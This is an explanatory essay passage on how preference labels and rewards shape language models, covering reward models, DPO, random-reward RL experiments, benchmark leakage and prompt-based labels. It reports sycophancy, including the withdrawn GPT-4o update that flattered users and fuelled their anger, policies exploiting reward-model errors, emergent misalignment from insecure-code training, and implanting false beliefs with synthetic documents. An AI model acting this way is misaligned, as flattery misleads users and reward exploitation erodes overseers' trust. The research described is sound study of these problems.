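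The pleasantness of praise is still relevant when the giver means it to communicate. Ho and colleagues doubt that people could just as easily use shocks to mean "right" and biscuits to mean "wrong", so rewards may carry their message partly because they are pleasant. People can also find a message in praise that the giver meant as reinforcement, as they did in the verbal conditioning experiments when they took approval as a hint.

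## How preference labels change a language model

TAMER predicts how a trainer will judge an action, while COACH makes an approved action more likely. Developers who train language models with preference labels usually do both. They first fit a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to change the language model's policy, the probability it gives to each possible answer to a prompt.

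*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers start with a model already trained on large amounts of text and on examples of good answers. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. In an example from *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a prompt asks for a drink, and one answer suggests coffee while the other suggests tea. If the rater picks coffee, that choice is one preference label.

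### From choices to scores

A reward model turns many such choices into a score *r* for each answer. It usually does so with the Bradley-Terry formula, which relates the scores of two answers to the chance that a rater prefers the first:

P(rater prefers A to B) = e^(*r*_A) / (e^(*r*_A) + e^(*r*_B))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. A lead of one point makes it 73 per cent, and a lead of two points 88 per cent. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

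Developers adjust the reward model until the labels they collected are as probable as possible. Suppose 73 of 100 raters prefer A. Each label for A pushes the difference between the scores up, by an amount proportional to the probability the formula still gives to B. Each label for B pushes it down, in proportion to the probability of A. When the formula predicts 73 per cent, 73 upward pushes of 0.27 exactly balance 27 downward pushes of 0.73. The difference therefore settles at

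*r*_A − *r*_B = ln(73/27) ≈ 0.99

Training the reward model is ordinary statistical inference about raters, and it doesn't yet change the language model's answers. The reward model is usually a copy of the starting model with an extra layer that produces a single number, so labels for one pair of answers also affect the scores of similar answers that nobody has rated.

We cannot tell from the score why the raters were split. Perhaps 73 people love coffee and 27 love tea, or perhaps all 100 were nearly indifferent. Splits like this are common. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) reports that raters agreed with each other 68 per cent of the time in one well-known project and 72 per cent in another.

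Developers can use the scores without changing the language model. The language model writes several answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The labels then only inform the choice of answer, as in TAMER, and the old behaviour returns as soon as the developers delete the reward model.

### From scores to behaviour

More often, developers use the scores to change the language model itself. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company describes giving the model a prompt, rating the response it writes, and updating the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The simplest rule of this kind is a policy-gradient rule called REINFORCE:

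change in *θ* = *η* × score × (gradient of log *π*(answer | prompt))

This is the COACH rule with a score in place of the trainer's feedback and *η* as the step size. The two rules match because the gradient of log *π* is the gradient of *π* divided by *π*. The settings *θ* are now the language model's parameters. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the rule makes a sequence of actions more likely if its total reward is positive, and less likely otherwise.

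This process resembles Thorndike's account of learning. The prompt is the situation, the answer is the response, and the score takes the place of satisfaction. A higher score strengthens the connection between prompt and answer more, as in the original law of effect, and a negative score weakens it. The model does not need to store the score or have any use for it.

The rule also strengthens weak answers much more than strong ones, as Stephens found "right" did in people. Suppose a model can give only answers A and B, and one parameter, the log odds of A, controls the choice. If the model gives A and receives a score of 1, the parameter rises by *η* times the probability of B. With *η* at 1, the probability of A rises from 50 to 62 per cent, but from 95 per cent it rises by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

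Unlike in Thorndike's law, no score is good or bad in itself, because the Bradley-Terry formula fixes only the differences between scores. Developers therefore usually subtract a reference score, such as the average, from each score. (Engineers call the reference score a baseline, but it is unrelated to the repetition rate expected without feedback.) Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 2. Without the subtraction, the rule strengthens whichever answer the model gives, but it strengthens A more than B. If developers subtract 2.5, the rule strengthens A and weakens B. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the subtraction does not bias the average update but often makes single updates less erratic. So the choice of reference score can determine whether an answer counts as "right" or "wrong" without changing what the model eventually learns.

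Another difference is that the score usually comes from the reward model, so no person needs to see the new answer. An error in the reward model then changes the policy just as a real preference would. Korbak and colleagues warn that language models can come to exploit such errors by producing answers that score well for reasons no rater intended.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

If developers simply maximise the average score, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer. Xiao and colleagues point out that a preference of 51 per cent to 49 is enough. If people were split that way between coffee and tea, the model would suggest coffee every time, and its answers would not reflect the preference for tea.

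Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. A perfect reward model would not prevent it, because the cause is the objective of maximising the score. They cite work on translation, summarisation and dialogue in which models trained this way became less fluent and more repetitive.

The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting model *π*₀. Developers maximise

average score − *β* × (average of log(*π*(answer) / *π*₀(answer)))

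The second average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. The number *β* sets the price of moving. The policy that does best under this penalty is

*π**(answer) = *π*₀(answer) × exp(score / *β*) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. If we substitute this *π** into the quantity that developers maximise, it becomes

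*β* × log *Z* − *β* × (KL divergence of *π* from *π**)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when the policy equals *π**, so *π** is the unique best policy.

Korbak and colleagues noticed that this formula has the form of Bayes' rule, in which the probability after seeing evidence is proportional to the probability before it times a term for the evidence. Here the starting model gives the probabilities before the evidence, and exp(score / *β*) is the evidence term. On this reading, training estimates how likely the starting model is to give each answer, given that the answer is good by the reward model's standard.

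They also argued that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. Maximising reward without the penalty makes language models degenerate. Some methods that bring a model close to a chosen target distribution work well even though they are not equivalent to reinforcement learning. They concluded that the training succeeds because it brings the model closer to the target, and that maximising reward is incidental.

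That argument explains well why the penalty matters, but the law of effect still describes each update. The Bayesian formula gives the probabilities the model would reach if training ran to completion, and training moves towards them through a rule like REINFORCE, with the penalty included in the score. A learner that strengthens rewarded answers, and is always pulled back towards its starting behaviour, can end up with the same probabilities as one that reasons by Bayes' rule, so we cannot tell from the final answers alone which kind of learner produced them.

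Real training may also stop well short of this optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that the equivalence holds as training converges, and that in practice an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping early. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation does not yet explain why the average score in training runs rises roughly with the square root of the divergence.

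### The same labels with three penalties

The effect of *β* is easiest to see with the 100 raters, 73 of whom preferred A. Dividing one answer's probability by the other's removes *Z*, which leaves

odds of A after training = (odds of A before training) × (73/27)^(1/*β*)

The table shows the probability of A at the optimum, if the model can give only these two answers.

| Probability of A in the starting model | After training with *β* = 1 | After training with *β* = 0.5 | After training with *β* = 0.1 |
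|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Depending on the developers' choice of *β*, a model that starts at 50:50 gives A 73 per cent of the time, 88 per cent of the time or practically always. The extra certainty comes from that choice, because the labels and the information in them are the same in each case.

The formula combines the starting model and the scores as Bayes' rule does, but the developers decide how much weight to give the evidence, which fits poorly with the Bayesian reading. Setting *β* to 0.1 raises the odds from the raters to the tenth power, which is like counting one witness's testimony ten times. The number of raters, however, makes no difference. If 7,300 of 10,000 people had preferred A, the difference in scores would still be 0.99 and the table would be the same. Someone who used the votes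 to work out which answer was correct should be far more confident after 10,000 votes than after 100.

Xiao and colleagues show that training matches the raters' split only when *β* is 1 and the starting model gives both answers equal probability. In their experiments with two small language models, the starting model very often put nearly all the probability on one of the two answers, perhaps because a longer answer's probability is the product of many more word probabilities. If the minority's preferred answer starts near zero, it can stay there whatever score the reward model gives it. They proposed a different penalty, designed to match the raters' proportions, which reduced the mismatch by 29 per cent in one model and 41 per cent in the other.

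Whether a model should match those proportions depends on the question. A café chain might want to know that 27 per cent of people prefer tea. But Rafailov and colleagues observe that we want a model to represent the fact that half the population believes a misconception, without asserting the misconception half the time.

### One stage instead of two

Rafailov and colleagues found that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation, starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the score:

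score = *β* × log(*π**(answer) / *π*₀(answer)) + *β* × log *Z*

An answer's score therefore shows in how much more likely training has made it. When we put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, the awkward term *β* × log *Z* is the same for both answers and cancels. The chance that a rater prefers A then depends only on the two policies:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

*d* = *β* × log(*π*(A) / *π*₀(A)) − *β* × log(*π*(B) / *π*₀(B))

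Developers now adjust the language model itself until this formula fits the labels. With 73 labels for A and 27 for B, *d* settles at 0.99, which gives the figures in the table.

Training on each label raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. This effect is larger when the model's implied scores rank the pair wrongly and smaller when they already match the rater's choice. In experiments, a simpler version without this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

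As a series of updates, training on preference labels looks like saying "right" after one answer and "wrong" after another. The same calculation also fits a statistical model of how raters choose to the choices they made, which is inference. I can find nothing in the arithmetic that makes one description correct and the other mistaken.

A separate reward model records what raters prefer, and developers can keep it without using it to train the language model. Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model, so the preferences are recorded only as changes in the language model's own tendencies. Developers can still recover them by comparing the trained model with the starting one, but they cannot remove their effect on the model's behaviour without undoing the training.

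Rafailov and colleagues found that direct preference optimisation did at least as well as the two-stage procedure in tests on models of up to six billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Xiao and colleagues cite later studies in which the two-stage procedure did better. One possible reason is that the two-stage procedure scores new answers as the model writes them, while direct preference optimisation learns from a fixed collection of answers.

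### What the label is information about

In Thorndike's vocabulary task, "right" meant that the learner had chosen the correct translation. A preference label can mean different things. A rater may prefer an answer because it is true, suits their taste, or agrees with them, and the Bradley-Terry formula treats all these choices alike.

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that a true reward function may not exist when people judge by subjective and possibly inconsistent preferences, so in matters of taste there may be nothing for a score to measure. They also consider a choice between two answers a very limited form of feedback, since people normally explain, correct and demonstrate as well.

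Raters' beliefs also affect the scores. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. For example, a rater who wants accurate answers may prefer long ones because they believe length shows care. The reward model then gives points for length, even when the answer is wrong.

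The best-studied case is sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a small bias among raters can become a large one in the model. Suppose a user states a false belief, and 55 per cent of raters prefer an answer that agrees with it over one that corrects it. If the starting model agrees half the time and *β* is 0.1, the optimal model agrees 88 per cent of the time. If the starting model agrees only once in a thousand answers, the optimal model still agrees less than 1 per cent of the time, so a low starting rate of agreement gives some protection.

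Shapira and colleagues show that when the penalty is strong and the formula fits the raters' choices, the direction of the change depends on the average log odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer over the correcting one. A simple count of their choices therefore does not always predict the direction. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60 per cent of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 per cent in the tenth, where agreeing would be absurd. Agreement wins 54 per cent of all votes, but the average log odds are slightly negative, so training would at first reduce agreement.

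To see how often real reward models score agreement above correction, they took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions.

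The reward models usually gave truthful answers higher scores, but there were many exceptions. When the researchers had a language model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others. This supports their explanation well, although the test only selected among answers and did not retrain the model.

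Raters might favour agreement because they find a supportive answer kinder, or because they share the user's mistake and think the agreeing answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that shared mistakes are the bigger problem when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Chatbot users do both when they click the thumbs-up button.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

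On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI said this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour more agreeable answers, and the company believed the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

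The thumbs data may not have caused the whole problem, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report the obvious comparison, a version trained without the thumbs signal.

OpenAI's checks before the release also failed to catch the problem. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. Because the model had been trained partly on users' approval, checking it partly by whether users approved was unlikely to reveal that they approved of the wrong thing.

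Later experiments confirm that people do approve. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models, including GPT-4o, with people who had answered similar requests for advice. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models supported the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

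They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, 800 of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality than replies that disapproved of what they had done. Sycophantic replies also left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Their ratings are the kind of judgement that developers collect, and a reward model fitted to them would give higher scores to replies that side with the user. However, these people were not supplying training labels, and the experiments had no neutral reply for comparison.

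If a thumbs-up means that the user liked the answer, a reward model that learns to favor pleasing answers has learned from accurate labels. The developers are mistaken, though, if they take a thumbs-up as evidence that the answer is good. Students in the pay-television interviews avoided this mistake when a confederate said "good," because they took the word as evidence of his opinion.

### Does a language model have an incentive?

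An experimenter can remove a person's incentive but keep the feedback. Wallach and Henle's subjects still heard "right", but they had no reason to give the same number again. This is hard to do with a language model during training, because the training program changes the model's parameters whether or not the model has a reason to repeat an answer.

Suppose developers stated in the prompt that high-scoring answers would be useless next time. If the model's answer scored well, a policy-gradient update would still make that answer more likely after that prompt, because the rule has no step for disregarding a score that is of no further use. In this respect, the rule automatically does to the model what Thorndike thought "right" does to people. This applies only to labels used to update the model's parameters, since a trained model can also receive labels in its prompt.

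Developers could remove the score, but then the model would not learn from it, which is like an experimenter saying nothing. They could also make the scores random, but that removes the information and leaves the reinforcement. Neither change is equivalent to telling a person that they will not need a correct answer again.

People nevertheless often say that a language model "wants" reward, and researchers disagree about whether this could be literally true. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained models do not, in general, aim for reward. By his definition, a system optimises reward if it would choose the reward over completing its task. If its task were to eat pizza, it would give up the pizza for the score. Turner limits his claim to policy-gradient methods like those described here, in which reward shapes the network. A model trained this way could become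 good at answering questions without having any goal that involves the score.

The rule supports this view. The score multiplies the update after the model has answered, and the calculation doesn't require the model to represent the score or to prefer a high one. Satisfaction works the same way in Thorndike's law.

Others argue that many learning programs do pursue reward. A program that plans ahead by comparing the rewards of possible actions has reward as its target, like the virtual dogs that walked in circles to collect praise. The questioner in *when is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of Turner's essay, notes that gwern had defended this view for a broad range of reinforcement-learning methods. A reply there argues that Turner's claim fails even for policy gradients, because of meta-learning. Training on many varied tasks can produce a network that runs its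 own learning process within each task. If the network does best by finding out what each task rewards, that inner process may come to seek reward, even though the outer rule only adjusted parameters.

Turner and his critics are partly answering different questions. The update rule does not by definition make reward a goal, as Turner says, but it also does not prevent a network from acquiring that goal, as his critics say. Ordinary behaviour may not show whether a particular model has acquired it. The withdrawn version of GPT-4o might have flattered people because flattery had preceded high scores in training, or because it had come to seek approval and flattery was a way to get it. Either would produce the same compliments in an ordinary conversation.

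A model that flatters users may have merely acquired the habit, or it may be seeking approval. Its behavior would reveal the difference only when flattery doesn't win approval, for example with a user who is known to reward blunt criticism. A model with only the habit should go on flattering this user, while one that sought approval should become blunt. Becoming blunt wouldn't prove that the model sought approval, however, because a model that simply follows the user's wishes would do the same.

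## Language models given uninformative labels, and labels they can read

It is hard to remove a language model's incentive during training, but easy to remove the information from its rewards. If a coin toss decides which answers score well, a policy-gradient rule still strengthens the answers that happened to score well, whether or not they were correct. An experimenter can also write the label into the text that the model reads, which makes "right" a statement about an answer instead of just a number that multiplies an update.

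### Rewarding answers by coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained models on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0, so the training needs no raters or reward model. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each problem and scores each answer by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average.

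Shao and colleagues mainly studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that its developers had specialised for mathematics. Before the experiment, it solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. They then trained it on other problems, changing only the rule that decided which answers earned a reward between runs.

| Answers that earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
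|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the one the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a wrong one that the model had often given | 24.1 |
| Half of all answers, picked at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in the required box | 13.8 |

Neither account of feedback predicts the result for random rewards. On the strengthening account, rewards given by coin toss should strengthen wrong answers as readily as right ones, and on the information account they give the model nothing to learn.

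Random rewards worked more slowly than correct ones. After 150 steps, the model solved 65.0 per cent of the problems when trained with random rewards and 78.2 per cent when trained with correct ones. Rewarding one answer in a thousand at random eventually helped about as much as rewarding 70 per cent of them. Rewarding none had no effect, as expected, because the method learns only from differences in reward between answers in the same group.

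Shao and colleagues repeated the training on eight more models. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every kind of reward except the random one, which gave less consistent results. The Llama and OLMo models, which come from other developers, mostly stayed about the same or got worse when the rewards were uninformative. Both OLMo models improved substantially only when the rewards were for correct answers.

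### What the random rewards strengthened

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It got 60.9 per cent of the answers with code right, but only 28.0 per cent of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6 per cent.

Suppose that nothing else changed, and that answers with and without code stayed as accurate as before. The model would then solve

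0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 ≈ 59 per cent

of the problems, which accounts for about 10 of the 21 points. The true contribution could be smaller if the model had been using code mainly on the easier problems.

Shao and colleagues also obtained much of the gain without training. When they made Qwen begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent. The same opening cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. When they withheld rewards from any answer that contained Python, rewarding the boxed format no longer helped Qwen, but rewarding correct answers still did. So rewarding correct answers can teach the model something beyond a preference for code, while the weaker rewards seem to have worked largely by making it do more of what it already did well.

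It is still unclear why coin tosses would favour code, since GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and so strengthens and weakens each kind of answer equally often in the long run. Shao and colleagues suspected clipping, which limits how much a word's probability can change over the several updates GRPO makes from one batch of answers. Once the probability has risen by more than 20 per cent, clipping blocks further increases but allows decreases. Once it has fallen by more than 20 per cent, clipping does the reverse.

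Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, use an example to show why clipping favours common words. A word with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, which balance each other. A word with a probability of 0.85 has limits at 0.68 and 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so only the lower limit ever affects that word. On average, clipping therefore raises the word's probability, whichever answers earned the reward.

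Random rewards gave no reliable gain when Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, although single runs rose or fell by chance. They left the exact mechanism behind the gains open in 2025, then attributed it to clipping in a February 2026 revision. If they are right, the rewards mainly keep the updates going, and the updates strengthen whatever the model already does most. Collins's habit process in people similarly strengthens key presses whether or not they were correct.

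Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree with the earlier findings about clipping. When they trained the same model, clipping never affected more than 0.2 per cent of the words. Their runs without clipping often improved, and some of their runs with it got worse. They also calculated that the main update is at least 17 times as large as clipping's correction. That ratio doesn't settle the question, because random pushes largely cancel over hundreds of updates, while a small push that always goes the same way adds up. Their training runs are better evidence because the results directly contradict those of the earlier runs.

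Chen and colleagues proposed instead that strong models improve because random rewards do them less damage. If *n* of the *G* answers in a group are correct, random rewards cost the correct answers, on average, a total push of

*n* × (*G* − *n*) / *G*

compared with accurate rewards. With 16 answers, the cost is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But the same expression gives the whole push that accurate rewards would have provided, so random rewards leave an average push of exactly zero. The calculation explains why a strong model has less to lose, but not why it gets better.

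### Had the model already seen the problems?

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had been trained on MATH-500 problems, so they gave it the first 60 per cent of each problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and answered 53.6 per cent of the unfinished problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none word for word and answered only 2 per cent correctly. Its training data had evidently included many of the MATH-500 problems, some probably with solutions.

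Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, such as long expressions with fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen on 700 problems and tested it on another 300. Its performance rose steadily when the reward depended on how close the answer was to the true value. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain. When they reversed the rewards, performance quickly collapsed.

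The original experiment also gives slight evidence of this. On AIME 2025, a competition whose problems appeared after the models' training data ended, correct rewards worked clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Wu and colleagues also questioned the starting score. Qwen's base models do much worse when problems are in the official chat format, because they had not learned to use it. Without the format, the base model already scored about as well as the model trained with reinforcement learning. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from learning the format. Thorndike made a similar mistake when he measured the effect of "wrong" against a baseline that was too low.

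Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorised answers inside the network. As training with incorrect rewards went on, Qwen gave higher probabilities to the answers in MATH-500 but lower ones to the full text of the problems. Llama and OLMo did not show this pattern. Yan and colleagues traced the retrieval of answers to layers 18 to 20 by copying internal activity from the trained model into the original one. They could raise or lower performance on the leaked problems by increasing or decreasing the activity of certain neurons in this region.

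For these tests, however, they counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This would also count problems the model solved by switching to a better method, so the procedure is partly circular. On LiveMathBench, the model improved slightly on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues thought these gains came from better formatting and from abilities the model already had, not from memory.

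Chen and colleagues argued that leakage cannot be the whole explanation, because other models also improved. A version of Llama trained on a stronger model's output improved from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before its training broke down. But they acknowledged signs that MATH-500 had been in the training data of both the original Llama and the stronger model. Unpublished problems would be a much better test.

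### Gains on newly generated problems

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, using newly generated arithmetic word problems and copies of OLMo-2 that its developers had saved at different points in its training. Two of the copies each solved 3.5 per cent of the problems at first, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5 and 55 per cent. A model's current score can therefore be a poor guide to how much further training will improve it.

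An early copy of OLMo-2 barely improved with either correct or random rewards. A copy from the end of its general training solved 2.5 per cent of the problems before the rewards. Correct rewards added an average of 79.5 percentage points, and random rewards added 4.3. OLMo-2's developers next trained it on higher-quality, more task-focused text. A copy from shortly after this stage began solved 13.5 per cent before the rewards, and random rewards added an average of 26.8 points.

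The eight runs behind that average varied widely. Four reached between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent, so the other four must have gained little or lost ground. Across twelve copies from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10. Random rewards can therefore greatly improve a model on problems it has never seen, but they do so erratically.

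Mao and colleagues also separated the effect of the learner from the effect of the answers. They took two copies of the model, one from the end of general training and one from just after, and had each write a set of answers. They assigned random rewards to both sets once, then trained each copy on each set 16 times with those same rewards.

| Who wrote the answers | Average gain of the earlier copy | Average gain of the later copy |
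|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later copy | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later copy gained more than the earlier one from each set. In its best run, it reached 80.0 per cent after training on the earlier copy's answers. The earlier copy solved only one problem in forty, so the later copy is very unlikely to have learned to solve the problems from those answers.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced every question with random words and symbols. One version kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, and the other left it out. Each version had 32 runs, all starting at 20.5 per cent accuracy. With the instruction, the best run ended at 68.5 per cent, although the model had seen no real problems during training. Without it, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. The instruction apparently prompted the model to behave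 as it does when solving problems, and some sequences of random updates made that behaviour more usable.

Mao and colleagues proved that if each reward is an independent coin toss, it carries no information about which answers are correct. The best run is a less pure example of training without that information than the average run, because picking the best run requires marking the runs against the correct answers.

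The choice of prompts seems to matter. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that random rewards on a broad range of prompts made a model's output more random and caused its abilities to collapse. The experiment used a small, controlled sequence-generation task, so it shows that this can happen but is weaker evidence of how often it does.

By autumn 2026, leaked problems seemed to explain much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but not the gains on newly generated problems. Researchers still disagreed about how much clipping contributed, though they agreed more closely that the rewards had drawn on abilities the models already had.

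The main consequence for the older dispute is that experiments need a suitable control group, because a model that improves after earning rewards for correct answers has not necessarily learned anything from their correctness. Shao and colleagues recommend comparing such results with those from random and format-only rewards, much as Lahey and Verplanck compared people who heard "right" and "wrong" with people who heard nothing.

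### Feedback in the prompt

When a user tells a chatbot "that was wrong, try again", the remark becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next answer. It does not change the model's parameters, so its effect disappears if the user deletes it. A label in the prompt can therefore influence the answer only while the model can read it, and cannot permanently strengthen anything. On the information account, a remembered outcome influences a person's choice in a similar way.

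A model that does better after reading "wrong" may not be using the label's meaning, because the extra words might have helped whatever they meant. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was so sensitive to its prompt that even meaningless placeholder text could raise its score considerably.

An experimenter can check this by attaching accurate, reversed and random labels to the same earlier answers. A model that takes the labels at face value should do best with the accurate ones and worst with the reversed ones. If all three kinds help equally, the labels have no more effect than the placeholder text did. A clever model might notice that the labels are reversed and still benefit from them, but it would then also be using the information in them.

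Wallach and Henle's experiment would fit into a prompt almost unchanged. The prompt could list words, the number given for each, and whether the number was right. One version would end by stating that right numbers will stay right, and the other by stating that they will change at random. If the model repeats right numbers only in the first case, it is using the labels as information.

This version would also avoid the uncertainty about when people heard the changed instructions of 1942. Most language models process text from left to right, so a sentence at the end of the prompt cannot change how the model processed the earlier outcomes. Any difference would have to come from how the model used those outcomes after reading the sentence.

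### Training on text marked good and bad

Developers can also put labels into a model's training text, so that the model reads the labels and its parameters change as well. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of using preference scores from the start of training. Of these, conditional training offered the best compromise between following preferences and keeping the model capable.

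*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes a procedure in which a reward model scores each sentence or line of the training text. The developers put a "good" marker before each sentence or line whose score reaches a threshold, and a "bad" marker before the rest. The language model learns to predict the text that follows each marker. To use the finished model, the developers supply the "good" marker and prevent the model from producing the "bad" one.

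In this procedure, training on a bad sentence makes that sentence more likely, though mainly after the "bad" marker, so the label does not weaken anything. The model learns which text goes with which label, and someone else later decides which label to supply.

The example of the 100 raters, 73 of whom preferred answer A to B, shows how this differs from reinforcement. If the developers mark the preferred answer in each comparison "good" and the other "bad", A makes up 73 per cent of the answers marked good and 27 per cent of those marked bad. A model that learns these proportions gives A 73 per cent of the time after the "good" marker and 27 per cent after the "bad" one. The developers can reverse its preference by changing the marker, which they could not do if they had used the labels only to strengthen A and weaken B.

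Korbak and colleagues found that conditional training preserved the model's performance on other tasks. Using feedback from the start also satisfied the preferences much better than ordinary training with feedback added at the end. They thought it better to avoid teaching a model unwanted behaviour than to remove it later. But conditional training still teaches the model to produce bad text, so its success depends on the model continuing to associate that text with its marker.

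### Statements marked as false

The same question arises when the label is an ordinary sentence. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on invented documents that present false facts as true, then testing whether the models treat those facts as true elsewhere. In one version, each document began with a warning that someone had inserted the document into the training data to make models believe something false.

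During training, the warnings helped keep the models from absorbing egregious falsehoods, but made little or no difference for more plausible ones. Yet when the researchers showed the models a document with a warning in a prompt and asked whether it was trustworthy, the models easily recognised the warning and identified the document as false.

When the researchers used a different label, an instruction to pretend that the information was true, training on the documents no longer changed what the model said in its ordinary, truthful role. Both labels indicate that the claim is false, but the instruction to pretend also gives the model a reason to produce the claim anyway, so the text that follows is closer to what the model would have written without further training.

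The size of the updates also affects how firmly a claim stays attached to its label. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on more than half a million texts about 1,025 facts. Before each document, a tag in the model's standing instructions stated the relevant fact, for example that a space probe had found Jupiter's Great Red Spot gone. The model learned to predict the document but not the tag.

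Within 64 steps at all three learning rates, the model came to treat a false fact as true whenever the tag contained it, and to the same degree. Without the tag, the model still treated the fact as true at the two higher rates, but not at the lowest. The text and the label were the same each time, so their effect on the model's general behaviour depended on the learning rate the developers had chosen. Similarly, the penalty *β* determines how strongly a model acts on the same preference labels.

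### The same answers under a different instruction

Inoculation prompting uses this attachment. Developers sometimes have to train a model on answers that combine wanted and unwanted behaviour. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. They then remove the instruction and hope that the unwanted behaviour disappears too.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tests this on models trained to write insecure computer code. Such training can make a model malicious in conversations unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers trained models on the same insecure code, but under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Afterwards, the models rarely showed this misalignment when they had no special instruction or were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

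The models had still learned it. The instruction "You are evil" brought it out fairly easily, and "You write insecure code" also did to some degree. Even "You write secure code" brought some of it out, presumably because that instruction, like the training text, mentioned code.

Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, sketch a theory of why the method works. Training makes the unwanted behaviour more frequent until it is as common as in the training answers. If the instruction alone makes the behaviour common, training changes little, so little can carry over to prompts without the instruction.

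An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose the unwanted behaviour appears in 5 per cent of the model's answers at first, and training under some instruction raises this to 90 per cent. Suppose also that the change in the behaviour's log odds carries over completely to prompts with no instruction.

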